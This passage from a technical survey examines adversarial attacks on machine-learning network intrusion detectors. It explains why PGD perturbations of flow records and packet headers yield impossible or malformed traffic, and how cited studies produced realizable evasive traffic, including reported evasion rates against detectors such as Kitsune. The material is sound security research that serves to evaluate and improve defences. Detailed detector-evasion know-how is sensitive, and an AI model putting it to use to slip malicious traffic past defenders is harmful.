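Some authors add statistical rules. Alhussien and colleagues require perturbed features to keep roughly their original mean and standard deviation. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, call a record consistent if its probability, given its class, exceeds a chosen threshold. This rule rejects impossible single values and impossible combinations, such as a year of birth later than the year of death, but it also rejects records that are merely rare. An unusually long flow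 can exist, so a study that groups it with impossible flows, such as those whose mean contradicts their total, overstates how much of an attack's output is impossible.

### A change of 0.05 to the running example

Suppose PGD attacks the flow record introduced earlier, with an l_∞ budget of 0.05. The loss rises with more packets, a larger mean size, a larger maximum, more SYN packets and a higher UDP column. It also rises with fewer bytes, a shorter duration and lower TCP and ICMP columns. The smallest packet has no effect on it. If these directions stay the same throughout, the attack ends here:

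| Feature | Original | Change in scaled value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | +0.05 | 15 |
| Bytes | 6,000 | −0.05 | 1,000 |
| Mean packet size | 600 bytes | +0.05 | 675 bytes |
| Smallest packet | 40 bytes | 0 | 40 bytes |
| Largest packet | 1,500 bytes | 0 (clipped) | 1,500 bytes |
| Duration | 2 s | −0.02 (clipped) | 0 s |
| SYN packets | 1 | +0.05 | 1.5 |
| Protocol (TCP, UDP, ICMP) | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.05, +0.05, 0) | (0.95, 0.05, 0) |

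Every value lies within its column's range, and the protocol columns still sum to 1. The mean packet size lies between the smallest and the largest, so the record also passes the ordering rule. Fifteen packets can also total 1,000 bytes, for example with fourteen packets of 40 bytes and one of 440.

The record is still impossible. Fifteen packets averaging 675 bytes would total 10,125 bytes, not 1,000, and the largest packet is bigger than the whole flow. A flow of fifteen packets cannot last zero seconds unless the extractor rounds durations to whole seconds, and computing its packet rate would require dividing by zero. A flow also cannot contain half a SYN packet, and (0.95, 0.05, 0) does not correspond to any protocol.

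### What rounding repairs

Rounding turns the protocol back into TCP and the SYN count into 1 or 2, both of which can occur because a client resends a lost SYN. It also removes much of the attack. An l_∞ budget of 0.5 or less cannot push the UDP column above the TCP column, so rounding always restores the original protocol. If the fractional protocol caused the misclassification, the rounded record no longer fools the model.

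The SYN count must be a whole number, and one packet is 0.10 on the scaled column, twice the budget. A perturbation that uses the full budget raises the count from 1 to 1.5. Rounding down to 1 cancels the change, and rounding up to 2 exceeds the limit. Rounding here moves the value by the whole budget, whereas rounding pixel values in an image uses little of it.

Rounding does not make the values consistent with each other. With 1,000 bytes and 15 packets, the mean packet size has to be 66.7 bytes, or 0.044 after scaling. The original value was 0.40, so the correction moves that column by about 0.36, seven times the budget. The largest packet then has to shrink from 1,500 bytes to at most 440, which moves its column by about 0.71.

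A different correction stays within the budget. Keeping 15 packets and a mean of 675 bytes requires a total of 10,125 bytes, which is 0.041 above the original value after scaling. With a positive duration, a whole SYN count and a valid protocol, this record obeys every rule in the table that applies to its columns. But the attack had lowered the byte count to raise the loss, and the correction puts the count above its original value, so the model may well classify the repaired record correctly again.

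The ball around the original therefore contains some valid records, but very few. Packet count, byte count and mean packet size satisfy the quotient rule only on a curved surface inside a three-dimensional box, and a surface has no volume. PGD's norm projection does not move points onto that surface. A *constraint projection* would, because it moves a record to a nearby one that obeys the domain constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues warn in a footnote to their 2021 paper that the two projections are different.

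Some published checks would also miss the problem. Grini and colleagues describe a filter for TCP records that checks the protocol columns, the binary features, the service and the flag, but not equations between columns. The rounded example would pass this filter if it had a TCP service and flag. How often an attack seems to break the rules therefore depends on which rules a study checks.

### What the gradient leaves out

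Each entry of the gradient is a partial derivative, so it assumes that one column moves while all the others stay still. For pixels that is a change someone can make. For the byte count it usually isn't, because sending more bytes in the same packets also raises the mean. With L for the loss, b for scaled bytes and m for the scaled mean, the real effect of sending more bytes is:

dL/db = ∂L/∂b + (∂L/∂m) · (dm/db)

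PGD uses only the first term when it changes the byte count. In the running example, 1,000 more bytes in ten packets move b by 0.01 and raise the mean by 100 bytes, which moves m by about 0.067. So dm/db is about 6.7. Suppose the partial derivatives are −1 for bytes and +0.5 for the mean. The sign step then lowers the byte count and raises the mean, which no sender can do with ten packets. The full derivative is −1 + 0.5 × 6.7, or about +2.3. A sender who wants to raise the loss should send more bytes, the opposite of what PGD does to that column. (The sum leaves out the smallest and largest packet, which might change too.)

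Categories are also a difficulty because a protocol column is always 0 or 1 in training, while the gradient describes the model's response to values in between. Mathov and colleagues call the derivative with respect to an unordered category "arbitrary at best".

### What training never teaches

A detector could in principle learn to treat contradictory records as suspicious, but ordinary training does not teach it to, because the training data contain few or none of them and have no label for "impossible".

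For example, suppose a dataset lists the packet count twice, so columns a and b are always equal. A neuron in the first layer multiplies them by weights w_a and w_b, which start at random values. Each training update changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so both weights change by the same amount and their difference stays at its random starting value. That difference has no effect on real records, where only the sum of the weights matters. But if PGD raises a by 0.05 and lowers b by 0.05, the neuron's input shifts by 0.05 · (w_a − w_b), which depends only on the weights' random starting values.

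Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version. They consider networks with one hidden layer, trained on data that satisfy ℓ independent linear equations among d columns. If k of the m hidden neurons are active for a given record, the part of the gradient that points away from all such data has a length of at least

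√(kℓ / (2md))

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. With 80 columns, 20 equations and half the neurons active, the bound is 0.25 and the probability at least 71%. The gradient can thus be steep in precisely the directions that break the rules.

The theorem supports this explanation but does not establish it for real detectors. With a single equation, its guaranteed probability is only 6%. It covers linear links, such as total bytes = bytes sent + bytes received, but not the nonlinear link between mean, total and count. A steep gradient also does not guarantee that a small change flips the classification. The paper proves separately that a small change does so, but under a condition that would require more than 2,500 equations for a network with ten hidden neurons and 80 columns, which is impossible. Melamed and colleagues also found that smaller starting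 weights or a penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) make the network more robust in these directions. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which restates the result, adds that nobody can calculate ℓ exactly for real datasets.

Image networks have the same weakness. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 98 directions capture 90% of the variation in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, so training hardly constrains the network in many of the other directions. A step in one of those directions makes an image slightly noisy, but it can turn a flow record into one that no packets could produce.

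### One budget for seconds, bytes and categories

In the running example, the same budget of 0.05 allows an attack to increase the packet count by 50%, cut the byte count by 83% and reduce the duration to zero, changes that are not equal by any common measure.

The amounts also depend on the training data. The byte column's range ends at 100,000 because that is the size of the largest flow in the example's training set. Adding one flow of a million bytes would stretch the range tenfold, and the same 0.05 would then allow a change of 50,000 bytes instead of 5,000. The file format sets a pixel's range, so the training data does not affect it.

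Categorical features are the hardest to fit on the same scale as numerical ones. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that switching a one-hot category moves a record a large, fixed l_2 distance. Changing TCP to UDP turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), a distance of √2, or about 1.41, which is more than moving any numerical column across its entire scaled range. An l_2 budget large enough to allow a change of category therefore hardly limits changes to the numerical columns.

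*TabAttackBench* (2025) compared attacks on several datasets, including Adult, in which 99 of the 105 columns encode categories. All the attacks except PGD strongly favoured numerical columns and largely ignored categorical ones. PGD's different behaviour is no advantage on traffic data if it gives the protocol field a fractional value.

Giving each column its own budget is a natural improvement, but the columns still vary independently, so most combinations of packets, bytes and mean size within the limits would remain impossible. Separate limits could allow a change of 5 packets but only a tenth of a second, and could keep the protocol fixed. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) credits Erdemir and colleagues with using unequal perturbations in PGD to get more realistic examples.

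### Counting columns or costs

Sheatsley's team and Mathov and colleagues prefer to measure perturbations with l_0, the number of features changed. Mathov and colleagues argue that large differences in scale between features compromise the l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms. In their 2021 paper, Sheatsley and colleagues say that norms other than l_0 "bear no meaningful interpretation" on mixed data, and that knowing which features an attacker can change is more informative than knowing how far the attacker can change all of them. Human perception, the usual reason for choosing l_2 or l_∞ on images, is irrelevant because nobody looks at a flow record to check whether it resembles the original. In NSL-KDD experiments by Sheatsley's team, successful l_0 attacks changed about four features on average.

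Counting changed features, as an l_0 budget does, avoids the problem of units but works poorly when features are arithmetically linked. Adding one 100-byte packet to the running example changes the packet count, the byte count, the mean and probably the duration, so one small edit counts as three or four changes. In a record with 80 columns, it could count as dozens. Altering only the mean counts as one change, even though the result is always invalid. An l_0 budget also doesn't limit how far each feature may move. It works best when few columns depend on one another, so it suits NSL-KDD, which has no column for mean packet size, better than CICIDS2017. Even in NSL-KDD, Sheatsley and Papernot's team note that some timing features are direct inverses of others.

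*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) measures a perturbation by its cost to the attacker instead of by distance. Its example is a fraudulent payment described by its amount and the device that sent it. Changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone costs the fraudster something, even though it makes no sense to ask whether the change is "imperceptible". A cost can be defined for any type of feature, and an increase can cost more or less than a decrease of the same size, which no norm allows.

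The attacker's cost seems a more relevant limit for traffic, since padding a flow takes little effort and removing data that an attack needs may be impossible. But this cost is hard to quantify. Kireev and colleagues concede that defenders may not know it, but argue that a lower bound is enough, because a detector that withstands attackers at that cost also withstands those for whom the same changes cost more. The rules are still needed, since their method searches only among records that the domain allows.

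### Small invalid changes and large valid ones

A smaller perturbation is safer on images, but not necessarily on flow records. In the running example, raising only the mean packet size from 600 to 615 bytes is a scaled change of 0.01, and the mean then no longer equals the total bytes divided by the packet count. Shrinking the perturbation budget reduces this mismatch but removes it only when the change is zero or smaller than the extractor's rounding.

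Conversely, the client could send the same mixture of packets for longer, for a total of 60 packets and 36,000 bytes in 12 seconds. The mean, smallest and largest packet sizes would stay the same, and there would still be one SYN. This record breaks none of the arithmetic rules, but PGD with a budget of 0.05 could never reach it because the packet column moves by 0.50.

In an example from CTU-13, Chernikova and Oprea's attack made a detector classify an infected machine's traffic as benign by adding 12 TCP connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages, with packets of 1,292 bytes. The new record was at an l_2 distance of 14 from the original in the 756-feature space. That distance is very large by the standards of image attacks, but it required only the 12 extra connections and left the machine's existing malicious traffic unchanged.

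## How perturbed packet fields become malformed

The flow-level rules about totals and means don't apply to a detector that reads packets directly, because its input contains no such statistics. But packets must still follow the protocol standards, which fix the position and meaning of every header bit, and the machines that handle a packet check several fields before accepting it.

### Headers and bytes as model inputs

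*New Directions in Automated Traffic Analysis* (Holland, Feamster and colleagues, 2020) describes nPrint, a program that turns packet headers into model inputs by giving every header bit its own column. IPv4 and TCP get 480 columns each because their headers can be up to 60 bytes long, and UDP and ICMP get 64 each. A column contains the bit, 0 or 1, or −1 if the packet has no such header, so a UDP packet has −1 in all 480 TCP columns. Payload bytes are optional, since encryption makes them useless for many tasks. With this input, a model given five packets at a time detected the attacks in CICIDS2017 with a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 99.9%.

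Other models read whole bytes, usually divided by 255. In *Adversarial Network Traffic*, Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili (2020) distinguish between models that label a single packet using its bytes and models that label a flow using the bytes of its first few packets. For flows, they multiply the bytes of client packets by +1 and those of server packets by −1.

Raw headers include fields that have little to do with whether traffic is malicious. nPrint keeps every bit, including the checksums. *UniNet* (2025) warns that models trained on header bits overfit to the source and destination addresses, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues leave out the IP header because it depends on which machines produced the traffic. If a model relies on addresses, PGD tends to change them, and a packet with a new destination address goes to a different machine.

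### Fractions of a bit and single units of a byte

A transmitted bit must be 0 or 1, so a perturbed value such as 0.95 has to be rounded. As with the one-hot protocol columns, rounding undoes the attack if the l_∞ budget is below 0.5. A larger budget can flip bits or push single columns to −1. A −1 in a single column would mean a TCP header with one bit missing.

Bytes are more like pixels in that rounding barely alters them, but the effect of changing a byte by one depends on its position in the field. Port 443 is stored as two bytes, 1 and 187, because 1 × 256 + 187 = 443. Adding one to the second byte gives port 444, while adding one to the first gives port 699.

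The TCP flags byte is a set of eight on/off bits rather than a quantity. Five of them are FIN (1), SYN (2), RST (4), PSH (8) and ACK (16). A plain acknowledgement has the value 16. Subtracting one gives 15, which turns ACK off and turns FIN, SYN, RST and PSH on.

A small change to a real packet can require a large change in its byte values. If a packet grows from 255 to 256 bytes, the two bytes of its length field go from (0, 255) to (1, 0). The second byte changes by 255, its full range, which is more than any small l_∞ budget allows.

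### Length fields

In the 1981 IP standard, the RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol*, the first byte of the header holds the version and the header's length in units of four bytes. An ordinary IPv4 packet has version 4 and length 5, so the byte is 0x45 in hexadecimal, or 69 in decimal. Subtracting one from that byte gives a header length of 16 bytes, below the minimum of 20. Baker (1995), in *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers*, tells routers to discard such a packet.

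The total length field gives the combined size of the header and data. Changing the field does not add or remove any data. If the field is 61 but only 60 bytes arrive, the packet appears truncated. Baker recommends that routers check for this and requires them to discard truncated packets. If the field is 59 and 60 bytes arrive, the receiver ignores the last byte.

### A checksum on two words

Both of those changes would also invalidate a checksum, a number that the sender computes from the packet so that the receiver can detect damage. *Computing the Internet Checksum* (Braden, Borman and Partridge, 1988) describes the method that IP, TCP and UDP share. The sender adds the data as 16-bit words, adding any carry out of the top bit back in at the bottom, then inverts every bit of the sum and stores the result as the checksum. The receiver adds the same words plus the checksum and should get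 0xFFFF, which is sixteen ones.

An IP header may begin with the words 0x4500 and 0x003C. The first contains the version, header length and type of service, and the second is a total length of 60 bytes. A real header has at least ten words, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

- Sum: 0x4500 + 0x003C = 0x453C
- Stored checksum, with every bit inverted: 0xBAC3
- Receiver's test: 0x453C + 0xBAC3 = 0xFFFF, so the packet passes

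Suppose a perturbation adds one to the second word. The sum becomes 0x453D, which requires a checksum of 0xBAC2, but the packet still contains 0xBAC3. The receiver computes 0x453D + 0xBAC3 = 0x10000. Adding the carry to the low 16 bits gives 0x0001, so the test fails.

PGD has no step that keeps the checksum consistent with the data it covers. If the checksum is one of the model's inputs, PGD changes it according to the loss gradient for that input, regardless of the sum of the other words. The result is unlikely to match that sum by chance. In a 1978 note reprinted by Braden and colleagues, William Plummer puts the chance that a C-bit checksum misses an error at no more than one in 2^C, or 1 in 65,536 for the 16-bit checksum here.

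The IP checksum covers only the IP header. The TCP checksum covers the TCP header and payload, along with the IP addresses, the protocol number and the segment's length. Changing one payload byte by one therefore breaks the TCP checksum but not the IP checksum, while changing an address breaks both. The current TCP standard, Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, says this checksum is "never optional". A UDP sender may omit the checksum, but a receiver must discard a packet whose checksum is present and wrong, according to the rules reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *UDP Checksums*.

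### Flags and connection state

Correcting the checksum would not fix the acknowledgement whose flag byte went from 16 to 15. That change sets SYN, FIN and RST, so the packet would signal the receiver to open, close and abort the connection at the same time. Eddy specifies that the receiver checks RST before SYN and ACK. If the packet has the sequence number the receiver expects next, the receiver aborts the connection.

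Other meaningless flag combinations do less damage. Once a connection is open, every packet needs the ACK flag, so the receiver drops a packet that has only PSH set. If a SYN arrives during an open connection, the standard recommends that the receiver send back an acknowledgement and drop the packet.

Sequence numbers depend on what has already happened in the connection. TCP numbers every byte of data, and each header gives the number of the first byte in that packet. The receiver keeps track of R, the next number it expects, and W, the amount of data it is willing to accept. A packet with data is acceptable if its first byte has a number S that satisfies

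R ≤ S < R + W

or if its last byte falls in the same range. (The numbers start again from zero after 2³² − 1.) Without an optional scaling feature, W is at most 65,535. The sequence number occupies four bytes, and adding one to the second of them raises it by 65,536. If the packet was the next one due, it now lies outside the window. The receiver drops it and replies with the number it was expecting.

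Similarly, the acknowledgement number must be greater than the sequence number of the oldest unacknowledged byte and no greater than that of the next byte to be sent. A number below this range marks an old duplicate, which is usually harmless. If the number is above the range, it acknowledges unsent data, and the receiver drops the packet.

A single packet does not contain the receiver's stored values of R, W, U and N, so checking packets one at a time cannot show whether these rules hold. Training data cannot supply a normal range for sequence numbers either, because the standard recommends computing each connection's starting number from a clock and a secret key. A packet-level check can therefore verify every length and checksum and still miss a packet that is invalid given the connection's current state.

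### Encrypted payloads

TCP has no cryptography of its own. Eddy explains that applications usually add it through TLS, which protects the payload but none of the TCP header, or IPsec, which can protect both. Part of that protection is an integrity check, in which the sender computes a tag from the data and a secret key, and the receiver verifies the tag before using the data. The tag is like a checksum that nobody can compute correctly without the key.

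If PGD changes one byte of ciphertext, the authentication tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the data. Correcting the TCP checksum lets the packet pass TCP's check, but the tag still doesn't match. A sender who has the key could compute a valid tag for the altered ciphertext, but the receiver would then decrypt a different message from the one intended.

### What happens to a malformed packet

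Hosts and routers usually discard a malformed packet. The IETF's *RFC 1122* (1989), a standard for machines connected to the internet, requires every host to verify the IP checksum and to "silently discard" a packet that fails, without sending an error message. Baker requires the same of routers and forbids any setting that turns the test off. A detector that copies traffic on its way to the receiver may still read the packet, and the model may well classify it as benign, but the message still won't get through.

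A malformed packet can exist, unlike a flow record whose mean contradicts its total. A machine can send a packet with a wrong checksum, and Baker lists an illegal header generated by the sender among the possible causes of a failed test. Whether the packet counts as realizable depends on its purpose. An infected machine has to accept a packet that carries a command, but packets meant only to fill a link don't need to be accepted, although those with bad IP headers would not get past the first router.

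Some header values can also change without harm if the checksum is correct. The time-to-live field can usually change by several units, and Baker forbids routers from dropping a packet because of the values of its reserved IP header bits. An attack restricted to such fields could keep its packets well-formed, but PGD doesn't distinguish them from other fields.

### Which fields can be recomputed

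After PGD changes some of a packet's fields, the sender can repair the packet by recomputing the fields that depend on them, but only if it has all the data the calculation needs.

| Field | Can the sender recompute it? | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| IP total length | Yes, by counting the bytes | The IP checksum |
| IP checksum | Yes, from the header | Nothing, but each router updates it |
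| TCP checksum | Yes, from the segment, addresses and length | Nothing |
| Sequence number | Yes, from the data already sent | Later packets, if the amount of data changes |
| Acknowledgement number | Only from what the other machine has sent | Nothing the sender can choose freely |
| Integrity tag | Only with the key | The receiver gets a different message if the ciphertext changed |

Recomputing a field changes the model's input again. Suppose the packet in the checksum example grows by four bytes, from 60 to 64. The length word changes from 0x003C to 0x0040, and the IP checksum changes from 0xBAC3 to 0xBABF, flipping five bits in each. In nPrint's format, these changes move ten columns the full distance between 0 and 1, not counting the new TCP checksum or the added bytes. The same changes are much smaller in a byte format, where one byte rises by four and another falls by four.

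As with a repaired flow record, the model may no longer misclassify a packet once its fields are recomputed, and running PGD again would change those fields. A model that doesn't take checksums as input avoids part of this problem, because correcting them doesn't change its input.

Each router on the path also lowers the time-to-live by at least one and updates the IP checksum to match. Time-to-live is the upper half of a 16-bit header word, so lowering it by one normally raises the checksum by 256. A detector several routers away therefore receives different values from the ones the sender set, and a perturbation that depends on exact header bits may not reach it intact.

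### Early attacks on packet-content classifiers

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues were among the first to attack models that read packet contents. These models sorted traffic into types such as internet calls, streaming, email and chat, rather than detecting intrusions. The team noted two obstacles that do not arise with images. The first packets are sent before the conversation is complete, and the other machine sends part of the traffic. They therefore used a *universal perturbation*, a single change computed in advance from recorded traffic and applied to many inputs.

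They also added content to the traffic instead of overwriting what was there, and small additions greatly reduced the performance of all the classifiers they tested. Adding content avoids most of the failures described above because the original data stays intact and the sender can compute lengths and checksums for the enlarged packet in the normal way. The receiving program still has to handle the unexpected content. But the result shows that models that take packets as input can be vulnerable to changes that leave the existing data alone, so the malformed output of plain PGD is not evidence that such a model is safe.

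Later work did not consistently follow this example. Vitorino and colleagues reviewed 98 publications in 2023 and found various studies in which researchers fed perturbed records straight to a model without checking whether a network could carry them. They illustrate the problem with Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by keeping many connections open with occasional packets. In their example, the server closes any connection that stays silent for 30 seconds. A perturbed flow with gaps of 22 to 28 seconds between packets still works. One with a shortest gap of 26 seconds and a longest of 24 is impossible. A third, with gaps of 18 to 32 seconds, could consist entirely of well-formed packets, but the server would close the connection during the longest gap.

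## Why a feature vector cannot simply be turned back into traffic

A sender can recompute a checksum from the packet. However, PGD's attack on a flow record produces only a row of numbers, so someone has to find traffic that would produce that row. Such traffic may not exist, even if the row satisfies every constraint specified in a study.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, built a general framework for attacks on objects that a program converts into numbers before a model reads them. Their own experiments use Android apps, but the framework also fits network traffic. An object z, such as an app or a series of packets, belongs to the *problem space*. Feature extraction φ turns it into a vector x = φ(z) in the feature space. PGD starts from x and returns x + δ*, where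 δ* is the change it has found. To use that result, an attacker needs a new object z′ for which

φ(z′) = x + δ*

Finding z′ is the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. It hardly arises for image files, because φ barely changes the input. If φ loses information but is differentiable, the problem is still manageable, because the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the original object. Neither condition usually holds for traffic. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang et al., 2021) describes feature extraction from traffic as neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker has to search for suitable packets.

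### Where extraction stops the gradient

Carrying a gradient back through φ requires knowing how much each feature changes when a packet changes slightly. For some features, this rate of change is useful. In the running example, making the 1,260-byte packet one byte longer raises the total by one byte and the mean by a tenth of a byte.

In a flow of ten packets, small changes to the packets' size or timing don't change the packet count, so the derivative of the count with respect to size and timing is zero. Adding a packet makes the count jump from 10 to 11, but an attacker can't tell from that derivative whether the jump would help.

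The largest and smallest packet sizes are nearly as unhelpful. Three packets share the maximum of 1,500 bytes, so the maximum falls only if all three are shortened. Changing the size of the 1,260-byte packet doesn't affect the maximum unless that packet becomes the largest.

Timeouts can change the number of flow records. Suppose an extractor closes each flow 120 seconds after its first packet, and the last packet of a long flow arrives after 119.9 seconds. If the sender delays that packet by 0.2 seconds, it starts a new flow. The first record loses the packet and its bytes, and the detector scores the new flow as a separate record. PGD can't account for this split, because its gradient only describes changes to the values in an existing record.

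Some models avoid most of this problem. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) describes classifiers that take the sequence of packet lengths, directions and time gaps as input, so PGD's output already has the form of a list of packets. The list can still describe impossible traffic; one of the paper's examples is TCP acknowledging a packet before it is sent.

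### Many packet sequences, or none

The running example's record came from three packets of 1,500 bytes, one of 1,260 and six of 40. One packet of 1,500 bytes, one of 40, four of 557 and four of 558 would produce the same record. Even the original sizes could occur in 504 orders, assuming the opening SYN is a 40-byte packet, and the eight middle packets could arrive at any time between the first and the last. The record does not include the payload, so we cannot tell from it which of these sequences, if any, still carries a working attack.

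Other records, including some that pass every check described so far, match no possible set of packets. One example is a record with 3 packets, 4,200 bytes in total, a mean packet size of 1,400 bytes, a smallest packet of 40 bytes and a largest of 1,500. The counts are whole numbers, the mean equals bytes divided by packets and lies between the smallest and the largest, and the total is below 1,500 bytes per packet. But the smallest and largest packets total 1,540 bytes, so the third would have to be 2,660 bytes long, which is more than the stated maximum.

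A study could rule out impossible totals for packet length by requiring the total to be at most the smallest packet length plus (n − 1) times the largest, for n packets. A record with 80 columns also has standard deviations, gaps between packets and statistics for each direction, which add further conditions. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) describes an attack on corrected CICIDS2017 records that preserved eight formulas relating derived features. The paper acknowledges that this removes only the most obvious contradictions and does not guarantee that a real packet sequence exists for each record.

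Even when a packet sequence matching the feature vector exists, the attacker may be unable to cause it. The same paper notes that features such as bytes per second depend partly on the victim's replies, which an attacker can influence only indirectly. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) therefore sorts features by whether the attacker controls them directly, indirectly or not at all. Its simulated attacker changes only the directly controlled features, and a projection then recomputes the totals that depend on them. Even so, the paper does not claim that editing a packet trace could produce every resulting vector.

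Traffic that the sender can produce may still be useless. Jin and Apostolaki give the example of delaying an internet call's packets until a classifier labels the call as web browsing. Every packet is valid and the sender can easily delay them, but the delays make conversation impossible. A distance limit on the features would not reveal this problem.

Authors increasingly state these limits. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes constraints that prevent negative byte counts and fractional packets, but warns that a real attacker may still be unable to produce the flows. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) change features without applying any protocol rules and treat the result as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that real traffic could have those features. That seems the right way to interpret most feature-space results.

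### Side-effect features

Pierazzi and colleagues write Ω for the constraints on features and Γ for the constraints on the object itself. A valid record satisfies Ω, while a realizable one comes from an object that satisfies Γ. The second set has four parts:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make, such as adding packets but not removing any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the framework relies on a chosen set of tests.
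- **Plausibility** means that the object looks normal to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives whatever happens before the model sees the object. Compression can erase a change to an image, for example.

Let T be a series of changes to the object z that satisfies Γ. Its features are usually not the ones PGD asked for:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

The extra term η contains the *side-effect features*, which change only because the object has to satisfy Γ. In software, adding one function call may require importing a library and supplying valid parameters, and the model may use those as features too.

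Suppose a PGD step in the running example raises the scaled packet count by 0.01, equivalent to one more packet, and changes no other feature. If the sender adds a 100-byte packet within the existing two seconds, the total rises to 6,100 bytes and the mean packet size falls to about 555 bytes. In scaled units, the byte count rises by 0.001 and the mean falls by 0.030, three times the intended change in packet count. Adding a 600-byte packet instead would leave the mean unchanged but raise the scaled byte count by 0.006.

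Side effects also depend on the object being modified. In a flow of 100 packets with the same mean, the extra 100-byte packet would lower the mean by only about 5 bytes. Because side effects do not follow the gradient, they can help the attack or ruin it. But if δ* is already the most damaging change that Ω allows, η cannot strengthen the attack and may weaken it.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to the correction a projection makes, since η moves an unreachable point to a reachable one. Unlike the norm projection in PGD, this projection usually has no formula, because nobody can write all of Γ as equations. The attacker therefore has to try changes and extract the features again.

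### Necessary but not sufficient

A feature-space attack can still be informative. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no feature-space attack exists, no attack on the object exists either, provided Ω permits every feature change that Γ permits. Suppose some T satisfies Γ and fools the model. Because the model takes only features as input, the feature change φ(T(z)) − x fools it too. Ω permits that change, so it is a successful feature-space attack.

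The proof depends on Ω being no stricter than Γ, and a PGD budget can easily violate that condition. The 60-packet version of the running example is possible traffic but lies far outside a budget of 0.05. A model that withstands every change within that budget may still misclassify the longer flow. PGD can also miss attacks inside the budget, so a failed run does not prove that the model is robust even there.

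A feature-space attack guarantees an attack on the object z if, for every change δ that satisfies the feature-space constraints Ω, some transformation T satisfies the problem-space constraints Γ and gives φ(T(z)) = x + δ. Images come close to meeting this condition because their pixels can be changed independently, but flow records do not.

This condition is stricter than logically necessary. A single reachable record that fools the model would be enough, but the attacker may not know in advance which one. A compromise, given in a corollary, is to attack only the features that the sender can set exactly. In the running example, duration nearly meets this requirement, because delaying the last packet lengthens the flow without affecting sizes or counts. If the record also includes packet rates and gap statistics, the same delay changes those too.

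In their Android experiments, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked a standard malware classifier and a version hardened so that attackers would have to change more features. Fooling the hardened version required larger feature changes, but the modified apps differed little in overall statistics from those that fooled the standard one. Measuring an attacker's effort by distance in the feature space, using an l_p norm, had made the defence look stronger than it was.

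### Three places to make a change

Researchers can introduce a change at different points between the sender and the model.

| Place | What the researcher changes | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vector | The numbers the model reads | Whether any packets produce them |
| Captured packets | A recording of past traffic | Whether a real network would deliver the same packets at the same times |
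| Sender's host | What the machine does | Whether the detector still raises an alert |

Editing captured packets avoids many impossible records because φ computes the features from actual packets. But Verkerken and colleagues argue that this method still gives the attacker too much control. A router recorded the packets after they had left the sender's machine. If a researcher adds bytes to one recorded packet, the rest of the recording stays the same. On a live network, a larger packet uses more bandwidth, which can change the timing and order of other packets, and some packets may be lost and need resending.

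They compare this to attacking a self-driving car's sign recognition. An attacker needs access to the car's computer to change pixels inside it, but anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. They use the term *host-space perturbation* for when an intruder achieves the same goal through a different set of operations on the intruder's own machine. This always produces real traffic, but it may not evade detection.

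### Searching for traffic near a target

Han and colleagues altered captured packets and used the feature space only to guide the changes. They first trained a neural network to generate feature vectors that a substitute model classified as benign and that lay close to the original malicious ones. These target vectors did not have to correspond to any real traffic. A search procedure then tried many altered versions of the malicious traffic, extracted each one's features and kept the version closest to the target. Because this approach only runs φ forwards, it needs neither the inverse of φ nor its gradient.

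The attacker in the main tests knew which features the detector used but nothing about its model. Kitsune, a detector that computes features for every packet, missed 56% to 99% of the malicious traffic it had previously detected, depending on the type of attack. Evasion rates were usually 10 to 20 percentage points higher when the attacker aimed at the generated targets rather than at ordinary benign features. For six other detectors tested on flow records from CICFlowMeter, evasion rates on two attacks ranged from 26% to 85%.

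The weakest result against Kitsune, on a flood attack, shows how far a target can be from what traffic can reach. The changes lowered the detector's anomaly scores by more than 99.99% on average, but the original scores were so extreme that 44% of the traffic still triggered an alert. The attacker could not close the remaining gap within the limits on delay and extra packets.

Han and colleagues also replayed the altered traffic on a simulated network to check that the attacks still worked. Each attack had the same final effect as before, although the flood attacks lost some bandwidth and other attacks slowed down. This check, which few studies make, supports their claim that the traffic was realizable, at least on a test network. Their method covers only detectors that ignore payloads, works offline on recorded traffic, and may fail when unrelated traffic to the same destination affects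 the features.

In *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) formally specified which features an attacker could influence, for example only those that depend on packet timing. A verification program then searched for a feature vector that met this specification and fooled the model. Unlike PGD, such a program is guaranteed to find a vector if one exists. A traffic generator then used that vector and a statistical model of packet sequences to build new packet captures.

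The paper reports that this outperformed PGD, while Flood's thesis claims only that it improved on standard attacks "in some cases". The guarantee covers the search for a vector, not its conversion back into packets. That conversion works because the generator already has a model of what the packets should look like, which a flow record does not contain.

Jin and Apostolaki run PGD, then use a logical solver to look for a packet sequence that is close to PGD's output, that the sender could produce, and that still serves its purpose. During the search, their program adds and removes constraints based on PGD's output, giving priority to those that contribute most to misclassification. It found such a sequence in a median of 35% of cases.

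### A review of 201 studies

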